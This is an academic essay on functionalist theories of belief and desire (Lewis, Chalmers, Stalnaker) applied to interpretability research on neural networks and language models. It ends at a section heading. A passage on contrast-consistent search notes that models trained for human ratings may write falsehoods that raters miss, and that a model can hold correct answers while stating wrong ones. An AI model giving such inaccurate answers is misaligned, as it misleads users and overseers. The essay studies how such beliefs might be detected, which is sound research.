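The record can count as having any inner organisation because the automaton's states have no parts. In Lewis's theory, by contrast, a belief and a desire exist at the same time and cause a decision together. Chalmers proposed the combinatorial state automaton, which has this feature. Each of its total states is a list of component states, and a system that implements it must have a separate physical region for each component.

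For example, Ann's state at the coffee machine might have one component for whether she believes that coffee is ready and another for whether she wants coffee. She presses the left button only if she has both the belief and the desire. Ann must have regions that would produce the right result in all four combinations of having or lacking each, including any that never occur. A single record of past inputs fails this test because no region of it could change the desire without changing the belief.

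A critic could propose a system in which every region keeps its own record of what all the regions have been doing. With three regions, each record would triple in length at every step, so after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original length. Chalmers concluded that such a system is probably physically impossible. He admitted that if one existed, his definition would wrongly count it as an implementation. He suggested that a single uniform mechanism may have to underlie each transition, but he did not develop the idea.

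His account also allows one system to implement several automata, as a computer does when it runs two programs. Shagrir (2012), in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, argues that theories which avoid Putnam's conclusion still allow one system to implement different complex automata at the same time. For Lewis, two sets of states would then realise a theory equally well, unless the automata also differ in their inputs and outputs.

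### A bucket that sells Coke

Peter Godfrey-Smith's *Triviality Arguments Against Functionalism* (2009) extends the argument to systems with inputs and outputs. Schiller, in *The Swapping Constraint*, explains it with Godfrey-Smith's example of a machine that takes 5-cent and 10-cent coins and sells Coke for 15 cents. It has three states, depending on how much money is in it:

| State | After a 5-cent coin | After a 10-cent coin |
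|---|---|---|
| **Empty** | Holds 5 cents; gives nothing | Holds 10 cents; gives nothing |
| **Holds 5 cents** | Holds 10 cents; gives nothing | Empty; gives a Coke |
| **Holds 10 cents** | Empty; gives a Coke | Empty; gives a Coke and 5 cents |

If we drop the coins into a bucket of water, each coin leaves the water in a new condition, and the ripples disturb the air above it in a way that depends on every coin so far. Over three coins there are fifteen possible conditions, including the starting one. We can group six of these as "empty", four as "holds 5 cents" and five as "holds 10 cents". A device above the bucket detects the disturbances and releases a Coke, a Coke with change, or nothing, according to a list. With this device attached, the bucket sells Coke correctly, and its groups of conditions follow the table.

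Godfrey-Smith calls the device a transducer layer, the part of a system that connects it to its surroundings, as the retina does in people. He argued that a suitable transducer layer could make any sufficiently complex system behave exactly like an intelligent agent. If any grouping counts as a state, the water would then have the same inner organisation as the agent. Godfrey-Smith's *Online Papers* describes the upshot of such arguments as being that functional descriptions either apply trivially to any complex system or only describe behaviour.

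Inputs and outputs therefore limit Putnam's trick but don't block it completely. They exclude the rock, which doesn't take an umbrella when clouds gather, and the bucket until someone builds the device. Lewis's clauses about elephants and umbrellas exclude far more systems than a theory that only numbers its inputs and outputs. But once a system behaves correctly, the internal clauses are easy to satisfy if we can group its physical conditions however we like. Lewis would then lose his reply to Dennett that Ella's inner states could settle whether Brown or Jones is right about her. Someone who could group her brain's conditions at will would find states that fit either account wherever its predictions succeed.

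In the bucket case, the device seems to be solely responsible for the right responses, since its list has to contain one for every pattern of ripples. But functionalists can't just require a closer match between physical states and roles, because they want very different physical systems to be able to have the same mental states. They need a rule that excludes the bucket's groups without excluding the varied conditions in which Ann expects rain.

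### Four possible restrictions

Lewis could require states to be natural, in the sense that the conditions in each group resemble one another. The rock's conditions in the first and third minutes have nothing in common that its conditions in the second minute lack. Chalmers doubted that there is an objective line between natural and unnatural states that could support this requirement. Lewis thought that naturalness is objective but comes in degrees, so he could let the most natural candidate occupy the role. (Whether a belief's content is natural is a separate question.) But this rule might exclude real mental states. Raatikainen's John would have had the same desire through either of two neural states, and someone's neurons may change a great deal over forty years while he goes on believing that Paris is in France. The neural states in each case may have little in common physically. Counting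 resemblance in what they do would admit them, but it would also admit the bucket's groups of conditions.

Chalmers's own rule requires each component to occupy a separate region. He pointed out that this wrongly excludes ordinary computers with virtual memory, which move a stored value from place to place and keep track of its location. But he couldn't simply drop the rule, because any feature of the whole system would then count as a component, and the record of inputs would qualify again. The rule is also awkward for Lewis, because no region of a map-like mind contains just one belief.

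Another rule is that someone could, in principle, change one state and leave the others alone, with the effects that the theory predicts. This allows for virtual memory, since a programmer can change a value wherever it is stored. If someone holds the switch in the second doll's arm open, the doll is no longer in the state of having both switches closed, but it still cries when pricked, so that state is not what makes it cry. However, the rule also excludes states that cannot vary separately. Nobody could remove Ann's belief that it is raining and leave her with the belief that it is raining and cold. If her mind is like a map, moving Collingwood on it changes what she believes about every suburb nearby.

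Schiller proposes that two conditions belong to the same state only if they could be swapped without changing how the system behaves. In an ordinary Coke machine, Monday's "empty" condition could replace Tuesday's. In the bucket, swapping two "empty" conditions would change the later ripples, and someone would have to rewrite the device's list. The test separates the two cases well, as long as it forbids such rewriting, but it might be too strict for anything that grows or ages. Suppose Ann expected rain once at age six and again at age sixty. The condition her brain was in at six might have very different effects in her brain at sixty.

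None of these rules is a platitude about belief or desire. Lewis could say they belong to the ordinary notions of a state and a cause, which his method takes for granted. This is most plausible for the rule about changing one state at a time, because people often find out what causes what by changing one thing and watching what happens.

### Mapping algorithms onto neural networks

AI researchers face the same problem when they try to find out how a neural network does a task. In a method called causal abstraction, they propose an algorithm with intermediate steps and look for activity in the network that plays the role of each step. To test a proposal, they run the network on one input and replace the activity thought to play a step's role with the corresponding activity from a run on another input. If the activity does play that role, the output should change as the algorithm predicts.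 The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of tests in which the output matches the algorithm's prediction.

A step need not correspond to particular neurons, so researchers first apply an alignment map, which redescribes the activity of each layer in terms of new variables. The map has to be reversible, so that changes to the new variables can be turned back into changes to the neurons. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if any reversible map is allowed. They proved that every algorithm for a task then fits every network perfectly, under five assumptions:

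- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activity in every layer.
- From every layer, some pattern of activity would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons and layers, in a suitable order, for the algorithm's steps.
- The network already gives the right answers.

The proof resembles Chalmers's argument about records. By the second assumption, every layer preserves a complete record of the input. Sutter and colleagues choose a map under which each new variable contains the whole record, so the value of any step in the algorithm can be read from it. An intervention may set the variables to a combination of values that no input would produce. The map then translates that combination into one of infinitely many unused patterns of activity that lead to the output the algorithm requires. Chalmers's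 false implementations had to grow enormously because a region of a given size can hold only a limited amount of information. The theorem avoids this by treating a neuron's activity as a number with infinitely many decimal places, which can encode a record of any length.

Real networks round their numbers, so the researchers also tested whether maps of this kind can be learned in practice. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate step, working out which name is repeated. The researchers used Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. With a flexible, non-linear map, the algorithm fitted even untrained models, whose parameters were random, with 100 per cent accuracy. Those models can't do the task, so the theorem doesn't cover this result. On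 a different task, comparing pairs of vectors, accuracy was over 80 per cent for a small untrained network.

These maps seem to have done the computing themselves, like the device above the bucket. When the researchers trained a map on sentences with one set of names, it worked on new sentences with the same names, but its accuracy was low on sentences with other names. This suggests a further restriction, that a grouping counts only if someone who learned it from some cases could apply it to new ones. Sutter and colleagues think such generalisation should matter, but they offer no rule for how much to require.

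Many researchers allow only linear maps, which acts as a kind of naturalness requirement. In these experiments, the maps rotate or reflect the axes along which researchers measure a layer's activity. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of a linear map rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, as one would hope. But Sutter and colleagues also cite evidence that language models arrange the days of the week around a circle and numbers along a helix, which a linear map might miss. They call this a dilemma, because linear maps may exclude real states, while unrestricted maps make every algorithm fit.

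Even strict limits on grouping can leave many candidates. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to check every circuit, or part of the network connecting inputs to output. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. When they interpreted each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate such as AND or OR, they found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit. They also tested two candidate algorithms and found that both fitted the network, with 159 ways in total of locating them in it with perfect interchange intervention accuracy.

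When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. These networks are tiny and their tasks very simple, and listing every interpretation is impossible in large networks. But the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Choosing the circuit with the fewest parts still left more than one explanation, and they doubted that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different account of what a network is doing.

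Lewis could treat some of this variety as harmless. Two circuits that run the same algorithm and differ by one idle neuron are like two candidates for Tibbles that differ by one loose hair. The variety matters more when the algorithms differ. A network could compute XOR by checking that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. It could also check whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first. Only the first method has an intermediate state for "both are true". If both methods fit a network perfectly, intervention tests of this kind cannot settle whether the network has such a state.

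## Whether rationality and simplicity can single out one set of beliefs and goals

Suppose we have a good rule for grouping physical conditions into states, and we agree which of Ann's inner states is her belief about the weather and which is her desire. An interpreter still has to work out what she believes about the weather and what she wants. Lewis expected the requirement that people be roughly rational to settle most of this. Simplicity might also help, since scientists regularly choose the simplest theory that fits their data.

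### Exchanging rain and dry weather

In *Inquiry* (1984), Stalnaker argued that rational action alone cannot determine what a person believes. Stanley, in *"Assertion" and Intentionality*, quotes the definitions behind this argument, which treat belief and desire as "correlative dispositional states of a potentially rational agent". On these definitions, to want something is to tend to do what would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to tend to do what would satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true. Because each definition refers to the other attitude, an interpreter can change a person's beliefs and desires together and still predict the same choices.

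Suppose Ann gives rain a probability of 0.8. Having an umbrella is worth 6 to her if it rains and 4 if it stays dry, while having none is worth 0 if it rains and 10 if it stays dry. Now exchange rain and dry weather throughout this description:

| | Probability of rain / dry | Value of umbrella in rain / dry | Value of no umbrella in rain / dry | Expected utility: take / leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
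| **Original** | 0.8 / 0.2 | 6 / 4 | 0 / 10 | 5.6 / 2 |
| **Exchanged** | 0.2 / 0.8 | 4 / 6 | 10 / 0 | 5.6 / 2 |

The expected utility of taking the umbrella is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 4 in the first row and 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 6 in the second. These are the same products in a different order, so the sum is the same. This holds for any number of possible worlds, as long as each world's probability and utilities move together. In the second row, Ann thinks it will probably stay dry, likes to carry an umbrella on dry days, and would most like to stand in the rain without one. These desires are odd, but she pursues them as rationally as she pursues her desires in the first row.

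A single input clause breaks the tie. Dark clouds tend to cause the belief that it will rain, and dark clouds put Ann into this state, so she should give rain a high probability. That excludes the beliefs in the second row, and also the desires, because someone who had those desires and gave rain a probability of 0.8 would expect 4.4 from taking the umbrella and 8 from leaving it, and so would leave it.

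Stalnaker generalised this remedy. He proposed that a person believes that P when they are in a state that, under optimal conditions, they would be in only if P, and because P. On this view, a state is a belief because of its connection with action, but it gets its content from its causes. Stanley cites Barry Loewer's requirement that a description of the optimal conditions must not mention other beliefs, or the account will be circular. This requirement is hard to meet, because clouds lead Ann to expect rain only if she doesn't believe they are painted scenery. Stalnaker also treated the content of a belief as a set of possible worlds, so propositions that are true in exactly the same worlds count as one. There is then only one mathematical truth, and everyone who knows that 0 = 0 knows it. Lewis avoids the circularity by defining the mental words together, but he also used possible worlds,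 so he has the same problem with mathematics.

### Exchanges that no evidence reveals

A clause about clouds can distinguish rain from dry weather because the two look and feel different. Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, described a swap of possible worlds that no input clause can rule out. He called two worlds equivalent if the subject has the same evidence and behaves the same way in both.

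Schwarz (2006), in *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, gives the example of Mary, who orders mushroom soup. She may want a mushroom soup that turns into a kangaroo when nobody is observing it, and think that she has received one. She says she wanted an ordinary mushroom soup, but she may take those words to mean the kind that turns into a kangaroo.

Take two equivalent worlds in which Mary gets her soup, and exchange their probabilities and utilities:

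| | Soup stays soup: probability / utility | Soup turns into a kangaroo: probability / utility | Total probability | Contribution to expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary Mary** | 0.49 / 10 | 0.01 / 0 | 0.5 | 4.9 |
| **Exchanged Mary** | 0.01 / 0 | 0.49 / 10 | 0.5 | 4.9 |

Mary has the same evidence in both worlds, so anything she learns either rules out both or leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. The two rows therefore imply the same behaviour, whatever happens to her. Lewis concluded that every reasonable interpretation has perverse rivals that fit equally well. On some of them, the subject expects the future to be nothing like the past, or wants everything out of sight to be horrible. He called the simplifications in his argument "dire", since he had left out intentions, changes in basic values and limits on logical ability, among other things. But he conjectured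 that putting them back would make no difference.

Schwarz's reply about grue grass was that some possible person in the same state would discover the difference. That does not help here, because nobody could ever observe the soup being a kangaroo. Stalnaker's causal condition does better. Soup never turns into a kangaroo, so none of Mary's states could occur only when, and because, her soup turns into one. But Lewis thought that causal links help to fix content only because thinkers have them in mind, so he looked for a constraint on the contents themselves.

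### What preferences leave open

Some representation theorems seem to contradict this, since they prove that a person's preferences determine her probabilities exactly and her utilities up to a choice of scale. In *Radical interpretation and decision theory*, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that no existing theorem can determine a real person's probabilities and utilities, because each one leaves several conflicting interpretations, requires preferences that nobody has, or starts from preferences that an interpreter who knew only the physical facts could not discover.

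Lewis and Davidson both admired a theorem that Ethan Bolker proved for Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory. Jeffrey's agents have preferences among propositions, which we can think of as pieces of news. The theorem asks relatively little of these preferences, but they fix only the product of a proposition's probability and its utility. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson illustrate the problem with a woman called Karla and two propositions. One is that it will snow in London in a certain December and she will have a successful career. The other is the same except that the snow falls in Copenhagen. Jeffrey gave a utility of 0 to any proposition that is bound to be true. On that scale, suppose the first column of figures represents Karla's preferences:

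| | First assignment: probability × utility | Second assignment: probability × utility |
|---|---|---|
| **Snow in London and a career** | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 |
| **Snow in Copenhagen and a career** | 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075 | 0.375 × 0.2 = 0.075 |

The second assignment comes from the first by multiplying each proposition's probability by one plus its utility, and dividing its original utility by the same amount. As long as every utility is above −1, the new probabilities still obey the laws of probability, and the new utilities rank the propositions in the same order. Karla therefore has the same preferences on both assignments, but she considers the Copenhagen proposition more likely than the London one only on the first, and less likely on the second.

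Davidson started from the sentences a person holds true, so for him the problem also affects how her language is interpreted. Suppose Karla holds a sentence true if its probability is above 0.5. If one assignment gives two of her sentences probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and another reverses these numbers, the assignments disagree about which sentence she holds true. An interpreter who tries to make the sentences she holds true come out true will then translate her differently depending on the assignment he uses.

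Decision theorists have found ways to remove this freedom, though for purposes other than interpretation. Leonard Savage's theorem requires preferences among all possible acts, where an act is any assignment of outcomes to circumstances. Some of these acts produce the same outcome whatever happens. Suppose Karla thinks that a meteorite may soon kill everybody. She would need an attitude to an act that had the same outcome whether the meteorite struck or humanity survived for another 200,000 years. Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu showed that the theorem needs only two such acts, but a sensible person would not think even one was possible.

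James Joyce's solution was to add facts about which propositions a person believes more strongly, but these are the facts the interpreter is trying to find. Richard Bradley added preferences among conditionals. Someone might prefer to learn that there will be white wine if dinner is chicken, rather than that there will be beer if dinner is beef. Karla can choose between chicken with wine and beef with beer, but none of her choices would reveal which conditional she prefers. Jeffrey's own theory yields a single ranking of beliefs if, for everything Karla considers, there is something she would like even more. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that people's desires are like this, and see no reason why only people with such desires should count as having beliefs.

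These points are decisive against an interpreter who has only preferences to work from. Elliott answers that Lewis also used evidence and causal roles. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson reply that the Principle of Charity cannot come first, because applying it requires knowing what Karla's evidence is and what she would have believed without it. Lewis avoided this circle by assigning everything at once. If Karla has spent years reading weather reports from both cities, and they show more snow in Copenhagen, then the second assignment fits her history badly. This is because of what people normally conclude from weather reports, since her preferences are equally consistent with both assignments.

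### The simplest explanation of what someone does

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether simplicity is enough to identify what a person wants. The question came from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program tries to infer people's goals from their behavior. Such programs usually assume that people choose well apart from random mistakes, but people also make systematic ones. A program that allows for systematic mistakes has to infer them together with the person's goals.

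Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function, R, assigns a number between −1 and 1 to every action in every situation. The planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy, which specifies what the person does in each situation. The planner includes all of the person's skill, bias and forgetfulness. If the person's actual policy is π, a pair (p, R) is compatible with it when p(R) = π. An observer who knows all of π still cannot deduce R, because every reward function is compatible with π under some planner, such as the one that produces π whatever the reward function is.

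Three compatible pairs, which Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate, are especially easy to construct. Suppose Ann's policy is to take her umbrella when there are dark clouds and leave it when the sky is clear.

| Pair | Reward function | Planner | What this implies about Ann |
|---|---|---|---|
| **(p_π, 0)** | 0 for every action | Produces π whatever the rewards are | She wants nothing and acts from fixed habit |
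| **(p_g, R_π)** | 1 for whatever she does in each situation, 0 for anything else | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | She wants to do exactly what she does, and never makes a mistake |
| **(−p_g, −R_π)** | −1 for whatever she does in each situation, 0 for anything else | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | She always does what she least wants to do |

They measured the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that prints a description of it, and proved that the degenerate pairs are among the simplest. Applying the planner in the simplest compatible pair to its reward function produces π, and a few more lines of program turn π into any of the three degenerate pairs. Each of the three is therefore at most a few lines longer than the simplest pair. The proof assumes a programming language that can express steps such as "find the largest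 number" briefly. In a sufficiently contrived language, the sensible description of Ann could be the single symbol 0.

A similar argument applies to opposite goals. If we reverse the sign of every reward in a sensible pair of planner and reward function, and use a planner that reverses the signs back before it plans, the policy stays the same and the program is barely longer. We therefore cannot use simplicity to distinguish someone who wants to stay dry and plans well from someone who wants to get wet and plans perversely.

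Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that a sensible pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. A sensible pair has to include the exact size of each bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A policy includes such effects but does not mark them as mistakes, and people from different cultures disagree about which choices are rational.

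Watching Ann for longer would not help, because the observer in the theorem already knows what she would do in every situation. The uncertainty could be a serious problem for a machine that tried to serve her. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues which implies that, whatever the machine does, its loss is at least half the greatest possible loss under some reward function it cannot rule out.

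However, a policy is only a list of responses, so the theorem does not cover an observer who can also look inside Ann. Lewis's definitions exclude the first degenerate pair because they require her desire to be an inner state that helps to make her take the umbrella, and the third because people tend to do what serves their desires. The second is suspect because hardly anyone wants, for its own sake, to do exactly what they are doing at every moment. All three objections rest on platitudes about people rather than on simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and argue that people must share some of them, since people often agree about one another's goals and mistakes. Their theorem therefore supports Lewis's view that common-sense psychology has to include presumptions about what people are likely to want.

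### Natural contents

Lewis added a presumption in favour of natural contents to exclude the perverse exchanges. The belief that all emeralds are green is a better candidate than the belief that they are all grue, because green things resemble one another more than grue things do.

*New Work for a Theory of Universals* applies this to a puzzle that Kripke found in Wittgenstein. A student doing sums intends to add. Quaddition is an operation that gives the same results as addition for small numbers, but gives 5 if any of the numbers is above a certain limit. If none of her sums includes a number above the limit, all her answers also fit an intention to quadd. What she would do with larger numbers may not settle the matter, since she might just give up and complain that the homework was too hard. Lewis answered that adding is going on in the same way, whereas quadding is doing one thing with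 small numbers and something else with big ones. Adding is the more natural thing to intend, so the student intends it unless something positive counts against this, such as a deliberate decision to start quadding.

Lewis thought that naturalness is part of what makes something the content of a thought, and that the problem of interpretation cannot be solved without it. He did not offer this as a discovery about human psychology.

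Naturalness can decide between some sets of beliefs and goals but not all. It counts against the second degenerate pair, whose reward function amounts to a long list of what Ann does in each situation. But wanting to get wet is no less natural than wanting to stay dry, so naturalness cannot exclude the reversed goals. It also doesn't help with Karla because, as Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out, two sets of probabilities for the same propositions need not differ in naturalness.

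Scholars dispute how much of Lewis's theory depends on this idea. Many readers think he held that a word means the most natural property that roughly fits how people use it. Weatherson, in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis’s Theory of Meaning*, agrees with Schwarz that this is a misreading, because Lewis explained what words mean by the beliefs and intentions of the people who use them. When other scholars defended the usual reading, Schwarz replied that Lewis did not believe in a language of thought whose words would need interpreting in this way. But Weatherson and Schwarz disagree about how much naturalness matters to thought.

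For Weatherson, naturalness matters because it affects what is rational to believe. Someone who has seen many green emeralds has enough evidence to conclude that all emeralds are green, but not that they are all grue, even though every emerald she has seen is both. An interpreter who credited her with the second belief would be accusing her of irrationality for no reason. Weatherson adds that the relevant kind of naturalness cannot be the kind physicists investigate. People reasonably generalise about colours, which are not fundamental. Being an electron may be fundamental, but someone who didn't know this would have no special reason to generalise from one electron to another.

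Weatherson's version of naturalness partly answers an objection from Stalnaker, who asked how naturalness could restrict a person's whole state of belief if she has no inner words. Stalnaker considered allowing only states that some theory in natural terms could describe, but found this too weak, because an interpreter can adjust someone's desires to suit new beliefs without using any unnatural ones. Weatherson's version applies directly to whole beliefs, such as the belief that one lives in a world where all emeralds are green. However, it seems to be little more than a standard of good reasoning.

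Schwarz thinks Lewis could give up naturalness without much loss. A saucer of mud is no less natural than a saucer of mushroom soup, so something else must explain why interpreters should not attribute a basic desire for mud. Common-sense psychology could include specific presumptions, such as that people do not want mud for its own sake and do not believe that soup turns into kangaroos. Schwarz also notes that Lewis left fundamental physics to discover which properties are natural, and doubts that common sense makes physics the authority on what people believe.

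Schwarz's proposal suits a definition by platitudes, because ordinary people would recognise these presumptions as their own. But nobody has a separate presumption against each of the endlessly many perverse beliefs. People who hear about the kangaroo soup for the first time reject it at once, probably because they assume that everyone expects unobserved things to behave like observed ones. That general assumption is close to what Weatherson means by naturalness, and it is a plausible platitude.

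### An algorithm for interpreting brains

June Ku's MetaEthical.AI is the most explicit attempt to turn constraints like these into a procedure. It is a computer program meant to specify what an AI system should value by working out what people value. In *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, Ku assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and of the adult human brains in it. Nobody could run such a program, but it can still define what a correct interpretation would be. The program also has access to the inside of the brain, unlike the observer in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

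The program first looks for the decision algorithm that a brain implements, which describes the brain in terms of degrees of belief and preferences. The algorithm has to be isomorphic to the brain's causal processes, with steps that match causes and effects in the brain, much as in Chalmers's account of implementation. It should also compress the person's behaviour, accounting for as much of it as possible with a short description. Finally, it should be charitable, representing her as coherent and good at pursuing her ends. Like Lewis, Ku considers how the brain would respond to every possible input, including those it never receives.

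The program then assigns contents to the algorithm's states. The simplest are sense data, which refer to their own occurrence, so a sensation of red is about that sensation. All other contents are logical and causal combinations of these. A thought about rain, for instance, might be about whatever causes certain sights, sounds and feelings on the skin.

The causal requirement excludes a planner that ignores rewards, provided states such as thirst affect what the brain does. But it does not exclude reversed goals. Suppose one part of Ann's brain gives staying dry a score of 10, and another part picks the option with the highest score. An interpreter can read the score as −10 and the second part as picking the lowest. Both readings describe the same causes, and the reversed one is hardly any longer, so only charity can rule it out. Whether it does depends on how the program measures charity.

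Ku wrote the program in setlX, a little-known language based on set theory. When a reader suggested that parts of it might be impossible to carry out, Ku replied that the only uncomputable step she knew of was finding the length of the shortest program, which an approximation could replace. About 42 per cent of the procedures had automated tests, mostly the easier ones, since code for an infinitely powerful computer is hard to test on a real one. Ku's proposal is far more precise than anything Lewis wrote about charity, but its standards may still differ from those of common sense.

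### Heaters, air conditioners and better explanations

Commenting on Ku's talk about the project, one reader objected that goals depend on more than what happens inside the head. In a simple thermostat, a two-metal strip bends as the temperature changes, opening or closing a switch. Nobody can tell the thermostat's goal without knowing whether the switch controls a heater or an air conditioner. To tell whether two such thermostats had conflicting goals, one would have to know what each was wired to.

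A superintelligence might conclude that humans value pleasant brain states if the first human it encountered had a wire stimulating the brain's pleasure centres. If it first encountered humans in their ancestral environment, it might conclude that they value nutritious food or healthy babies, even though the brains would be basically the same in both cases.

Ku replied that the simplest systems refer only to their own sensory states, and that whether a system refers to outside things depends on how it reasons. If its states change as good reasoning about causes requires, the content "the cause of this and that sensory state" explains its workings and behaviour better than "this sensory state" does. Ku also distinguished what a phrase means from what it applies to. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" may apply to exactly the same animals, but they differ in meaning. What a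 phrase applies to depends on the outside world. Its meaning, in her sense, is a rule that gives what it would apply to in each possible world, and the workings of a brain alone could determine this rule.

This is close to Lewis's account of narrow content, according to which Oscar thinks of water as the liquid he has heard of under that name. But it does not fully answer the objection. Suppose the thermostat's switch closes when the strip gets cold. If the switch controls a heater, the strip stays at a fairly steady temperature. If it controls an air conditioner, the cold strip gets colder. So even if the thermostat's goal concerned only its own strip, that goal would seem to be a steady temperature with the heater and extreme cold with the air conditioner, although the mechanism is the same. Ku could answer that a thermostat is too simple to have goals, because nothing in it represents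 what the switch will do. Ann, by contrast, expects to feel warmer after she turns on a heater, and that expectation is inside her.

The reader accepted that reference to things outside a system might depend on what explains the system better, and was not defending a causal theory of reference. But the reader asked, "better explanation for whom?" A being with perfect knowledge of Ann's brain could predict her every movement from the laws of physics without keeping track of what she believed or wanted. The reader would want such a being to interpret people by their own standards for what counts as a belief or a goal.

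This question is awkward for Ku, since her program assumes the knowledge and computing power that such a being would have. Compression only partly answers it. A short description of Ann's behaviour may well mention beliefs, but a complete description of her particles need not, so someone has to choose to describe her behaviour. Lewis could reply that the standards are those of the people who use the word "belief", and that the platitudes express them. The being that predicts everything from physics would have no use for the word, but it could still find out whether Ann's states fit the platitudes, and the answer would not depend on its interests. Ku could say the same if her measure of charity matches the presumptions ordinary people make about one another.

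## Searching for beliefs inside language models by their role

Ku's program would need unlimited computing power, but researchers have run a small search of the same kind on real language models. They write down a few relations that should hold among a model's beliefs, then look inside the model for something that satisfies them. Nearly all of these relations are internal clauses, so the results show how well such clauses identify beliefs in practice.

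### Contrast-consistent search

A language model trained to imitate people's writing may repeat their mistakes, and one trained to get high ratings from people may write falsehoods that the raters miss. Burns, Ye and colleagues therefore tried to find what a model represents as true from its inner workings instead of its output, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They also avoided using human-supplied answers, since those may be wrong too.

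The method, contrast-consistent search, starts with a set of yes-or-no questions, each written out with both answers, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". When a language model processes a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers record the activations at the end of each text. They then subtract the average activations for all the "Yes" texts from those for each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts, so that the final word no longer separates the two groups.

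A probe is a small program that estimates something from a model's activations. This one takes a weighted sum of the activations and squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. Each choice of weights corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations. If p⁺ is the probe's value for the "Yes" text and p⁻ its value for the "No" text, the search looks for the weights that give the lowest average, over all the questions, of this loss:

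L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two values add up to one, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second measures confidence and rules out the uninformative solution in which every value is 0.5. The loss is defined without reference to cats, mammals or correct answers.

Burns and colleagues tried this on six models and ten sets of questions. They left one model out of the average because it had been trained on nine of the ten sets. For the other five, the search answered 71.2 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 67.2 per cent when the models were asked directly, after a correction for their bias towards certain answers, and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained on the correct answers. They also put wrongly answered questions before each new one. This lowered the accuracy of one model's own answers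 from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the accuracy of the search went from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. So the model still contained information about the right answers when it was giving wrong ones.

The loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the better result, which requires knowing some correct answers. They suggested that conjunctions could identify the "true" end instead, because "and" would behave like "or" if "true" and "false" were swapped.

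### A Ramsey sentence for a neural network

In a 2023 post written for a team of six that included June Ku, Hänni described this search as a case of Ramsification, Lewis's method of replacing theoretical words with variables. One clause of the theory is that the "truthiness" of a proposition is the opposite of the truthiness of its negation, and the other is that a proposition or its negation should be close to fully truthy. Ramsification replaces "truthiness" with a variable, and the search is for the feature of the model that comes closest to satisfying both clauses. The loss measures how close a feature comes, whereas Lewis never supplied a numerical measure of near-realisation.

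Hänni saw two problems with Ramsification in general. It is unclear what the variables range over, and some convoluted meaning will probably fit any theory very well. To address these, he proposed considering only features that a trained model has learned. A network that has learned to do something useful has presumably found reasonable ways of classifying things, so most of its features should be fairly natural. He acknowledged that nobody could yet list a model's features. In practice, the search covers every direction in a layer's activations, including many that are not features.

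The post proposes similar searches for probabilities, for plans and for preferences. To find preferences, researchers would show a model pairs of lotteries and look for a feature that registers which lottery it prefers. Let r(A, B) run from 1, if the model prefers lottery A, to −1, if it prefers B. The feature should satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the conditions under which someone's preferences among lotteries match the expected values of some utility function. For two of the axioms, Hänni's loss terms amount to:

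- **Completeness:** [r(A, B) + r(B, A)]², which is zero when swapping the order of the lotteries reverses the sign.
- **Independence:** −r(A, B) × r(A′, B′), where A′ and B′ are the same two lotteries after each has been mixed with a third in equal proportion. This is low when the mixing leaves the preference unchanged.

Transitivity works like a rule of inference, by which an agent that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. The remaining axiom requires, roughly, that if A is better than B, adding a tiny chance of something worse to A should not make it the worse choice.

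Hänni pointed out that these conditions are far too easy to meet, because the expectation of any random variable satisfies them. A random variable is any quantity that depends on the outcome, such as the number of letters in a drink's name. An even chance of coffee or soup has an expected 5 letters, and a certainty of coffee has 6. Mixing each half and half with a certainty of tea gives 4 and 4.5, so the second lottery still has the higher expected number. A feature that tracked expected letters, expected price, or the exact opposite of the model's preferences would therefore pass every test for a preference. Hänni suggested prompting or training the model in ways that make its preferences more prominent.

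In what Hänni called the "hyperoptimistic limit", researchers would write down how beliefs and goals combine to produce choices, and use that description to find both at once. This would apply Lewis's package deal to a language model, and it would also face Stalnaker's objection about exchanging rain and dry weather. When Hänni wrote, the team had not run any of the new experiments.

### Why any feature will do

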